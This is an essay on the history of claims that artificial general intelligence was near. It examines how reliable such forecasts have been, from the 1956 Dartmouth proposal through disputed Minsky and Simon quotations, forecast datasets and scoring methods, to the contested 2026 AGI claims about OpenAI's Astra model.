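# What the record of failed near-term AGI announcements says about insider timeline claims

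## What was being predicted, and who was predicting it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Since the late 1950s, there have been public claims from some of the people trying to build one that it was years or a few decades away, and from other people that it was remote or could never exist. Enough of the deadlines have now passed for both sides to have a track record.

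The important word in the definition is "general". Programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or prove theorems show intelligence in one area, and researchers call them narrow AI. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a mid-2000s book, Pennachin and Goertzel required a general system to solve problems across domains as a human can, learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem as it meets more of them. Generality is also separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

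Forecast dates vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses AGI to mean a system that does most economically valuable work at human level or above. Surveys of experts usually ask about human-level or "high-level" machine intelligence, a similar but stricter standard that requires machines to outperform people at every task. In one large survey that the RAND study cites, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

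### One aim, two names

The phrase "artificial intelligence" originally meant general machine intelligence. It comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, an August 1955 funding request by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten men to work for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The machines they had in mind would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these abilities in a summer. They considered the computers of 1955 a smaller obstacle than their own inability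 to write programs that made full use of them.

McCarthy chose the name deliberately. He and Shannon had been editing a collection of papers for which Shannon wanted a modest title with no hint of machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. For the summer study he therefore wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", as he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987). The summer produced little. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 requested, most participants stayed only briefly, and they did no real joint work. The name stuck, though Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had brought one of the few working programs, kept saying "complex information processing" for some years.

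By the end of the twentieth century, most AI researchers were no longer trying to build general intelligence. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, describes how researchers in the 1970s and 1980s turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions, partly because the general problem had proved hard. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about the original aim. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" implied that existing programs were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, admits that he didn't love the term tremendously. It did echo the "g factor",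 the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, Gubrud (1997) applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. Goertzel heard of the paper only years later. Wang notes that for many who adopted the new term, AGI is just the old AI with a G added to distinguish it from narrow AI.

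### The field from 1956 to 2026

Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. Some of the field's founders thought a human-level machine might need only a couple of decades of work. Chess encouraged them because many believed that whoever worked out the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. The most ambitious projects were in symbolic AI, the approach of programming intelligence as explicit rules and symbols. A famous one, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing from solving them. Most publications of the period give no dates for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser raises the possibility that doubters had less reason to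 write down their doubts.

Funders then withdrew some of their money. In 1966 an advisory committee found no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and the *Lighthill Report* (1973) set off a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. At about the same time DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its spending on AI.

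Some histories call this the first "AI winter". The historian Thomas Haigh thinks it never happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, he describes a research community that grew steadily through the decade. Membership of the AI group within the ACM, a large society of computing professionals, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the number of researchers could grow while the general aim faded. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seem to have discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

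The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules of thumb to a narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" computer project in 1981, American and British programmes followed, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Senior researchers expected trouble and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn their colleagues. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and a later column in Communications of the ACM dates the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, from this collapse. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful narrow programs. On that reading, a firm that overspent on expert systems in 1986 had misjudged a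 software market, which is poor evidence about anyone's AGI dates.

A small group kept pursuing the older aim during the slump. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". The first AGI workshop, in 2006, drew around 40 researchers, who started a conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, progressed rapidly from 2012, and several large companies began to describe their results as steps towards AGI. ChatGPT and other language models then made the term familiar to the general public. By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra. Other researchers dispute this.

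### Insiders, skeptics and timeline claims

An insider is someone who founds, leads or works in a project that aims to build general AI. The engineers who maintained R1 do not qualify, because their project did not have that aim. People can change their roles and views, so a statement counts as an insider's claim only if the speaker was an insider when making it. If a laboratory head promises AGI within ten years, then resigns and spends the next decade arguing that nobody can build it, the promise is an insider's claim and the later arguments are not.

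Shannon is a real but milder example, a founder who doubted the methods of his day but did not call AGI remote. Six years after signing the Dartmouth proposal, he told a panel that efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any that existed then. He gave no date, and he thought the hardware could well follow if someone solved the theoretical problem.

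A skeptic is someone who publicly argues that AGI, or a named step towards it, is far off or impossible. Insiders can be skeptics too, since the definition depends on what people argue and not on where they work. Lighthill was an outsider who described how AI appears "to a lay person after two months" of reading and conversation. He found progress disappointing, most of all in the robot-building that was supposed to link practical automation with the study of the brain. He is a borderline case because criticizing past work is not the same as making a forecast. He counts as a skeptic because he defended the proposition that the general-purpose robot was a mirage in a BBC debate of June 1973.

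A timeline claim is a public statement that gives or implies a time when AGI, or a named step towards it, will or will not have arrived. Simon's 1957 remark that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future" barely qualifies. The phrase suggests a few decades, and Muehlhauser reads it that way, but it gives no year by which the prediction would have failed. McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years is almost uninformative despite its numbers, because it could be wrong only if the machine arrived before 1982 or had still not arrived by 2477.

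### Being wrong and being too sure

A prediction is an early error if its date falls before the event, and a late error if its date falls after. An early error shows once the date passes without the event, but a prediction such as "not in this century" can be proven wrong only if the machine is built before the century ends. So as long as AGI does not exist, the record of predictions about it can show only early errors, however wrong the skeptics may be. Predictions about lesser steps, such as beating the world chess champion, allow a fairer comparison because those events have happened, and errors in both directions can be seen.

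Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, and underconfidence means stating less. In arguments about AI the word "overconfident" gets attached to three separate faults:

- **A date that is too early.** This is an error of direction. A researcher in 1965 whose best guess was 1990, but who would not have been surprised by 2050, was perhaps wrong without being especially sure.
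- **A range that is too narrow.** A forecaster gives ranges that ought to contain the true date eight times in ten, and they contain it three times in ten. The ranges can lie too late as easily as too early.
- **A probability that is too high.** A forecaster attaches 90 per cent to a series of claims and half of them come true. One miss would prove little, since a person who is right to say 90 per cent still misses one time in ten.

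An invented example shows how a skeptic can be overconfident. In 1970 an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a machine will referee a professional football match by 1980, while a critic is 99 per cent sure that no machine will do so before 2070. A machine first referees one in 2010. The engineer's date was 30 years too early and the critic's was 60 years too late, but the engineer had allowed a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the critic only 1 per cent. A single case can't establish how well either of them judges their own certainty, but the critic's error is stronger evidence of overconfidence. A colleague who had said "2040, give or take fifty years" would also have been off by 30 years, but 2010 would have fallen within the stated range.

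Underconfidence gets less attention than overconfidence, perhaps because it embarrasses nobody. Someone who gave each of twenty such steps a 50% chance of happening on time, and then saw nineteen of them do so, would have had reason to speak up.

### What the failures might show

Leaders of frontier AI laboratories are among the forecasters who now place AGI one to four years away, according to Sarma and colleagues. How much should the earlier failures lower trust in such a claim?

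A list of missed deadlines is not enough to show that insiders know nothing about timing, since a forecaster who always halves the true wait still knows which things will come sooner. If insiders do know nothing, a laboratory head's estimate of three years is no more informative than an estimate of thirty, and both should give way to other evidence. Some insiders have come close to conceding such ignorance. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that "researchers' intuitions about the prospects of their AI projects are highly chancy", a few lines after rating the chances of their own project as excellent. Wang goes further and treats any date for AGI as a personal opinion, because researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. That seems too strong when a prediction specifies how to test it.

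Or insiders may be biased in a consistent direction, which a listener can correct for. If events had regularly taken three times as long as insiders predicted, a listener could read "three years" as nine. This correction works only if the factor is roughly the same across people and decades, and estimating it requires a fair number of predictions of events that have since happened. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the whole enterprise.

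The failures may also support the weaker claim that certain kinds of insiders, making certain kinds of arguments, were wrong often enough to justify some distrust, though there is no reliable figure for how much. If the skeptics did no better at predicting the steps that both sides named, then much of the problem was that it is hard to predict when something will be invented before anyone knows how to make it. In that case, someone who discounts the insiders' predictions has no obvious reason to trust the skeptics' instead.

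## Collecting the predictions and checking that they were made

Most lists of failed AI predictions consist of quotations that one writer copied from another. Some are accurate. Others lost their context or picked up a new date along the way, and the supposed speaker of one of the most famous denied ever having said it. A record fit for scoring takes five steps:

1. Search in a way that does not favour striking statements.
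2. Trace each quotation to the place where it first appeared.
3. Read the pages around it, to see what the speaker was predicting and on what conditions.
4. Remove duplicates, including reprints of the same passage.
5. Log what the speaker was working on at that date, which decides whether the claim counts as an insider's.

A bad search does the most damage because later checks can remove false entries but can't reveal missing ones. In an essay on how well futurists predict, Luu limited this problem by starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and then looking up what each had predicted. A search for AGI predictions could similarly start with a list of everyone who worked on general AI in, say, 1965, and look up what each published about timing. The list would also show that many of them published nothing on the subject.

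### The main dataset

The largest collection began with a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, could use 95 of them as timeline predictions. Their scheme puts conditional scenarios, plans and arguments that AI is impossible into other categories. That makes sense in a study of dates, but it excludes skeptics who say AI will never arrive.

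Of the 95 predictions, 62 came from people classed as experts and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. "Expert" covered anyone with relevant knowledge, including software developers, so it is a much wider group than insiders. Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median member of a group of experts. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he released one version with his estimates and one without, and encouraged readers to decide on their criteria and then make their own estimates from the second. One entry is his own guess from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by.

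AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, later cut the 95 predictions to 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the main reasons. Some entries were summaries of large surveys rather than one person's statement, some repeated data from another source, and some did not seem to be about general AI. AI Impacts also removed data collected in a biased way and added a few predictions that the first search had missed. Most deleted entries remain in the spreadsheet with an explanation.

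AI Impacts also kept only one prediction when someone made two less than ten years apart, a cut that is harder to accept when the aim is to score individuals. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper and had moved to about 1994 by 1970, so the rule would discard one of his predictions. This stops people who predict often from dominating an average, but it also hides whether they changed their minds as the evidence came in. A record of individual performance should keep both predictions and count the person once in any average.

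Muehlhauser had helped to commission the original collection, and four years later he was one of its more useful critics. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by origin:

| Origin | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who emerged as a group in the 1990s | 18 |
| People Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Other | 29 |

These add up to 75, most likely because of an error in the last row. Muehlhauser writes that the first three categories cover about 70% of the forecasts. They contain 46, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so "other" is probably 19.

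The corrected table still describes a narrow sample. The futurists shared mailing lists or corresponded regularly, so their eighteen forecasts provide less evidence than eighteen independent ones would. The 23 entries from Kruel's interviews resemble a small survey, because Kruel, a transhumanist, asked everyone much the same questions. Most of his interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist group. Much of what the searchers found therefore came from sources close to them. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that they had missed. Much of the dataset also rests on secondary sources, and he often found discrepancies when he compared such sources with the originals.

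Each forecaster's role at the time of the prediction also needs checking. Muehlhauser describes Shane Legg, one of Kruel's interviewees, as a future co-founder of DeepMind, but Legg had co-founded the company in 2010, before the interviews began. Anyone who relied on that description would misclassify an insider's forecast as an outsider's.

A similar problem affects the whole period before 2000. AI Impacts labelled people as AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists or "other". Among the early predictors, it counted seven AI researchers, eight futurists, three others and no AGI researchers. Hardly anyone used the name "AGI researcher" before 2000, but someone who led a project to build general intelligence in 1960 was still an insider. The label therefore separates AGI researchers from the rest of the field only among recent predictors, and the median date those AGI researchers gave,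 2033, has not yet arrived. Scoring the insiders of the 1960s requires checking the individual claims and what each speaker was trying to build.

### What Minsky may have told *Life*

One of the best-known predictions of near-term AGI appeared in the 20 November 1970 issue of Life, a mass-market American magazine, in an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that when he checked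 this with other researchers, many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply.

The Los Angeles Times (1997) repeated the quotation as something Minsky "told Life magazine". Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's article as their example of the view that AI is imminent. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, part of an online archive of failed forecasts, gives the prediction a deadline of 1978 and marks it as closed.

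Minsky said he never made the prediction, and Muehlhauser gathered the evidence for this denial from three books. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, Minsky was so angry that he wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, says Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, and that a letter denouncing the article followed. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had at the time shared McCarthy's view that, with hard work, an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. His account of his earlier view is weak evidence, because the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky expressing it dates from 1981.

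Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the robot's name. His description of the robot is a more serious problem. He wrote that he hurried after Shakey as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, and that it looked into each open room, found a platform, pushed a ramp against it and shoved a block off the top. Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems throughout his visit. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

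Other accounts of the robot support Raphael's. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, dates the new computer to 1970 and a rewrite of much of the software to around the same time. Feigenbaum adds that the robot probably never travelled a kilometre in total. At the speed Darrach gave, four miles an hour, that distance would have taken under ten minutes. Nilsson described its vision as "really quite primitive", even in the rooms the team had specially painted for it.

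The article had some basis in fact, though. Shakey did use the baseboards to correct its position, as Darrach wrote, and Bill Gates remembered an SRI film in which it moved objects so it could go up a ramp. Darrach may have taken what the team told him and written it up as a scene he had watched. If so, he could also have turned a joke or a heavily qualified remark into a calm prediction.

Two accounts of Minsky's character bear on whether he said this, but neither is strong evidence about a single conversation in 1970. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan recalls a former associate warning that Minsky liked to make outrageous remarks, which makes the quotation easier to believe. Electronics (1967), however, reported that Minsky generally avoided even the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction.

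The timing of the denial matters more. Minsky and Raphael both had a motive to disown an embarrassing article, but if McCorduck and Crevier are right, Minsky objected when it appeared, years before the prediction could fail, so he was not trying to escape a missed deadline. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, and without one we can't tell whether Minsky rejected the whole statement, the number of years or only the tone. The unnamed colleagues' estimate of "15 years" can't corroborate the quotation, because it comes from the same reporter. The printed wording deserves little trust, but Minsky may well have said something like it.

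### What Simon meant by "any work"

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The source of this prediction, his most quoted, is clear, but people usually quote the sentence without the argument around it, which leaves its meaning in question.

To work out which jobs people would have in 1980, Simon used the economic principle of comparative advantage, which assigns work by how productive each worker is at one task relative to another, not by who is better at each task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or dig 10 metres of trench, and a person can check 10 invoices or dig 5 metres. The machine is better at both, but it gives up checking 100 ÷ 10 = 10 invoices for each metre it digs, while the person gives up only 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If machine time is limited, it makes sense for the machine to check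 invoices and the person to dig.

On this basis Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest relative advantage. He listed work that requires responding flexibly to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving that nobody has reduced to a routine, and face-to-face services. People would spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it. This forecast for 1980 is much more modest than the famous sentence suggests on its own.

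Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level machine intelligence. The passage supports only part of that. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so it doesn't weaken the claim about what machines could do. Simon also separated the two points himself, introducing the twenty-year claim with "technologically" and the list of surviving human jobs with "economically". The wording of the claim is a better reason to doubt that he meant human-level machine intelligence, because a thousand specialised machines, each able to do one job, would together satisfy "any work that a man can do" without any of them being an AGI. If Simon thought machines would be relatively weak at unfamiliar problems, he may have been imagining something of that kind.

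The record should therefore list Simon's prediction as genuine, published in 1960, with a deadline of 1980. He made a claim about technical capability, not employment, so it should not be scored as a forecast of mass unemployment. It is unclear whether he meant that one machine would have to do it all.

Copying has also changed the predicted dates. American Heritage (2001) gave Simon's date as 1985, probably because the passage appeared again in a 1965 book and someone counted twenty years from there. A collector who works from secondary sources could easily count one prediction as two failures, one for 1980 and one for 1985. The same article quotes Minsky as saying, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." *Life* had quoted him as saying that, if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets, and gave no number of years. If the later version came from there, a disputed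 joke has become a dated forecast. Even Muehlhauser, a careful writer, transcribed the *Life* quotation with a few words different from the printed text, though the differences are harmless.

### Who speaks and who gets quoted

Even if every quotation were genuine and complete, the record would lean towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why. People who expect AGI in ten years have an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers have a reason to print it, while people who expect it in a hundred years will probably write about something else. People are also more likely to join a field if they expect it to progress, so experts tend to be optimists. But people also like to state views that others don't hold, which adds very late dates to the record as well as very early ones.

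Collectors can also add bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. Kapor bet that none would, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's, though both had committed themselves to the same year. A subtler form of this bias is hard to avoid. If ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AGI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 have any reason to mention it.

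AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys, which also include people who have no strong wish to speak publicly. Median dates in the surveys were later by something under a decade, a very rough figure based mostly on recent predictions. The gap may have been larger in the early years. Muehlhauser reproduces a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, in which 42% expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than fifty years. All six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' version of the dataset put it less than thirty years away. This is only weak evidence of a larger gap, because six predictions are very few and most were made before the survey, when the mood was more optimistic.

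People then filter the statements a second time by choosing which ones to repeat. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in close partnership for about 15 years until then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". A journalist looking for a foolish prophecy would pass over such a hedged estimate and quote Minsky's supposed prediction of three to eight years.

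All this makes insiders as a group look more optimistic than they were, though each missed date is still a miss. It matters less for judging a laboratory head who announces a date today, because that is also a volunteered public statement and can fairly be compared with earlier ones. Surveys are the better source for what ordinary researchers believed.

Some quotations are disputed, either because the supposed speaker denied them or because nobody can trace them to an original. Dropping them all would let forecasters erase their failures by denying them, but keeping them all may charge people with failures that a careless reporter created. The sensible rule is to calculate every result with and without the disputed quotations, and to publish both if they differ. Nobody doubts that Simon wrote his sentence, so it stays in, with a note on its meaning.

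An invented example shows the effect the rule can have. Suppose five founders of the field predicted waits of 10, 20, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the *Life* quotation adds a sixth prediction of 5 years, using Armstrong's midpoint method. The average wait falls from 21 years to about 18 and the median stays at 20, so a conclusion about the typical founder would hold with or without the quotation. But the shortest wait falls from 10 years to 5, so any claim about how extreme the founders' optimism became would rest on Darrach's word alone.

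## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Even when a prediction's author, date and wording have been confirmed, it can be impossible to judge whether it came true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate predictions of ten years or more usually are, on any subject. He learned little, because the few large evaluations he found had serious flaws. He then commissioned a follow-up to an unusually transparent evaluation from the same researchers, but its results were also hard to learn from.

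Vague wording makes many forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast said that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a machine that passed IQ tests and did nothing else would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by the same year is much easier to check. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the actual figure in the follow-up study was still a guess, because its two sources disagreed substantially and one of them counted from age 15. The arrival of AGI is harder to check than the size of a population, and no statistical office tracks it.

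Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence, and a word like "likely" is too vague to show whether they were overconfident.

Some forecasts are also much easier than others, and a forecaster can build a good record by predicting only what is nearly certain. In AI the easy prediction has long been "not yet". Even if AGI arrived in 2026, anyone who said in any year from 1956 to 2015 that it was more than ten years away would have been right, even without knowing anything about computers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in a long study of experts' political forecasts by fixing the possible answers in advance. When a question had two answers, he could compare the expert with a "dart-throwing chimp", which would guess at random and be right half the time. "When will AGI arrive?" has no fixed set of answers, so forecasters can't be compared with random guessing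 in this way.

Muehlhauser's remaining reasons limit what anyone can conclude from scored forecasts. Most long-range exercises had no plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. It is also hard to say why one method beat another without a randomised trial. If people who extrapolated computer speeds did better than people who relied on intuition, the extrapolation may not be the reason. And it is unclear how far results in one subject apply to another. Tetlock's study came closest to avoiding the other faults, but the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 book mostly looked three to five years ahead and covered topics such as elections and defence budgets. More of his long-range results came out in 2023.

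### From words to years

Few forecasters simply name a year, so Armstrong and Sotala's midpoint method required judgement calls, as Armstrong acknowledged. For example, a forecaster who says "within thirty years" could mean thirty years as the far end of a range or as a best guess.

AI Impacts identifies two years for each statement. The **minimum probable year** is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The **maximum improbable year** is the latest year by which it implies that such AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maximum improbable year of 2080 but no minimum probable year, because the speaker hasn't said when AI will come.

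Suppose that in 2000 one person says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing. If the second phrase describes a range, the midpoint method gives 2100 for the first speaker and 2050 for the second. AI Impacts' method gives both a minimum probable year of 2100. It also gives the first speaker a maximum improbable year of 2100, but gives the second none, since "within" allows for AI next year. This records what each of them said more accurately, but if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the method records 3000, even though they would probably have agreed to a much earlier date.

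The choice of method matters less across the whole dataset than these examples suggest. The median prediction is 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's method, 2037 by minimum probable year and 2033 by maximum improbable year. For a single person's claim, a fifty-year difference between methods can change whether the prediction counts as having come true.

Four rules keep most of the information and avoid the worst distortions:

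1. If a claim names a year or a wait, use it. If it gives a range, use the centre and report both ends.
2. If a claim sets a deadline, such as "within twenty years" or "by 2000", judge it at the deadline and use the deadline to calculate any ratio. This is generous to the forecaster, who may have expected the event sooner.
3. If a claim is a denial, such as "not before 2050", treat the year as the earliest that the speaker allows. Only an earlier arrival can prove it wrong.
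4. Score the event that the speaker described, and don't let the speaker decide whether it has happened.

### Measuring the miss

The wait ratio compares the wait that someone predicted with the wait that followed:

wait ratio = (predicted year − year of the claim) ÷ (actual year − year of the claim)

Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait gives a measure of a forecast's error. If someone said in 1980 that a thing would happen in 1990, and it happened in 2020, the ratio is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A ratio below 1 means the predicted date was too early, and a ratio above 1 means it was too late. Ratios allow a fair comparison between short and long forecasts, because a ten-year miss is large for a two-year forecast but small for a hundred-year one. The geometric mean is a better average for these ratios than the ordinary mean. If one forecaster predicts half the true wait and another predicts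 double, they are equally wrong in opposite directions, but the ordinary mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the pair look late. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1. The median also works for larger groups.

If the event hasn't happened, the ratio is unknown but has an upper bound. Suppose someone predicted in 1980 that an event would happen in 1990, and it still hasn't happened in 2026. The wait is already 46 years, so the ratio can be at most 10 ÷ 46, or about 0.22, and this bound falls each year the event doesn't happen. The bound is useful only when it is below 1. A claim from 2016 that something was thirty years away has a bound of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, so the claim could still prove early, late or exactly right.

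Stated probabilities need a different measure, the **Brier score**, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. In the invented case of the football-refereeing machine, the engineer who was 90 per cent sure of 1980 scores 0.81, and the critic who was 99 per cent sure that no machine would manage it before 2070 scores 0.98.

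Muehlhauser complains that some studies used scoring rules that didn't reliably reward people for reporting what they believed. The Brier score, where lower is better, does reward this. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*. Their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by being honest.

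Many claims give a probability only in words. "More probable than not" means anything above 50 per cent, so the score is between 0.25 and 1 if the event does not happen, and below 0.25 if it does.

### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived".

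OpenAI and Nvidia both had something to sell. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted, but his reason then was that AI agents had become popular.

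Neither executive specified a definition or a test. A week after the release, the AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that adopted the term in the 2000s, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. The society acknowledges that the field has no generally accepted test. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (which asks whether a machine can originate something its designers can't account for), a test in which a robot makes coffee, and Nils Nilsson's proposal to see whether machines can do the jobs that people do for pay. Astra has no results on some of these tests. For the imitation game, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead.

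The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, appeared within days of the AGI claims, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

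The result that Brockman boasted about came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores. Astra got 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test preserved its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the first condition, and Astra fell short of that standard. The higher score still deserves some weight, since people also keep their train of thought between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to separate humans from AI, so even a cautious institution was wrong at a late stage. But it defines AGI as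 the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Other researchers disagreed with Brockman and Huang for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do trivial things that Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no definition stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that "AGI" was very poorly defined and an irrelevant marketing term.

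Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, had earlier proposed ten very different tasks with Miles Brundage and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus judged that Astra met one or two of the ten, according to *“AGI时代”真的来了？* ("Has the 'AGI Era' Really Come?", 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

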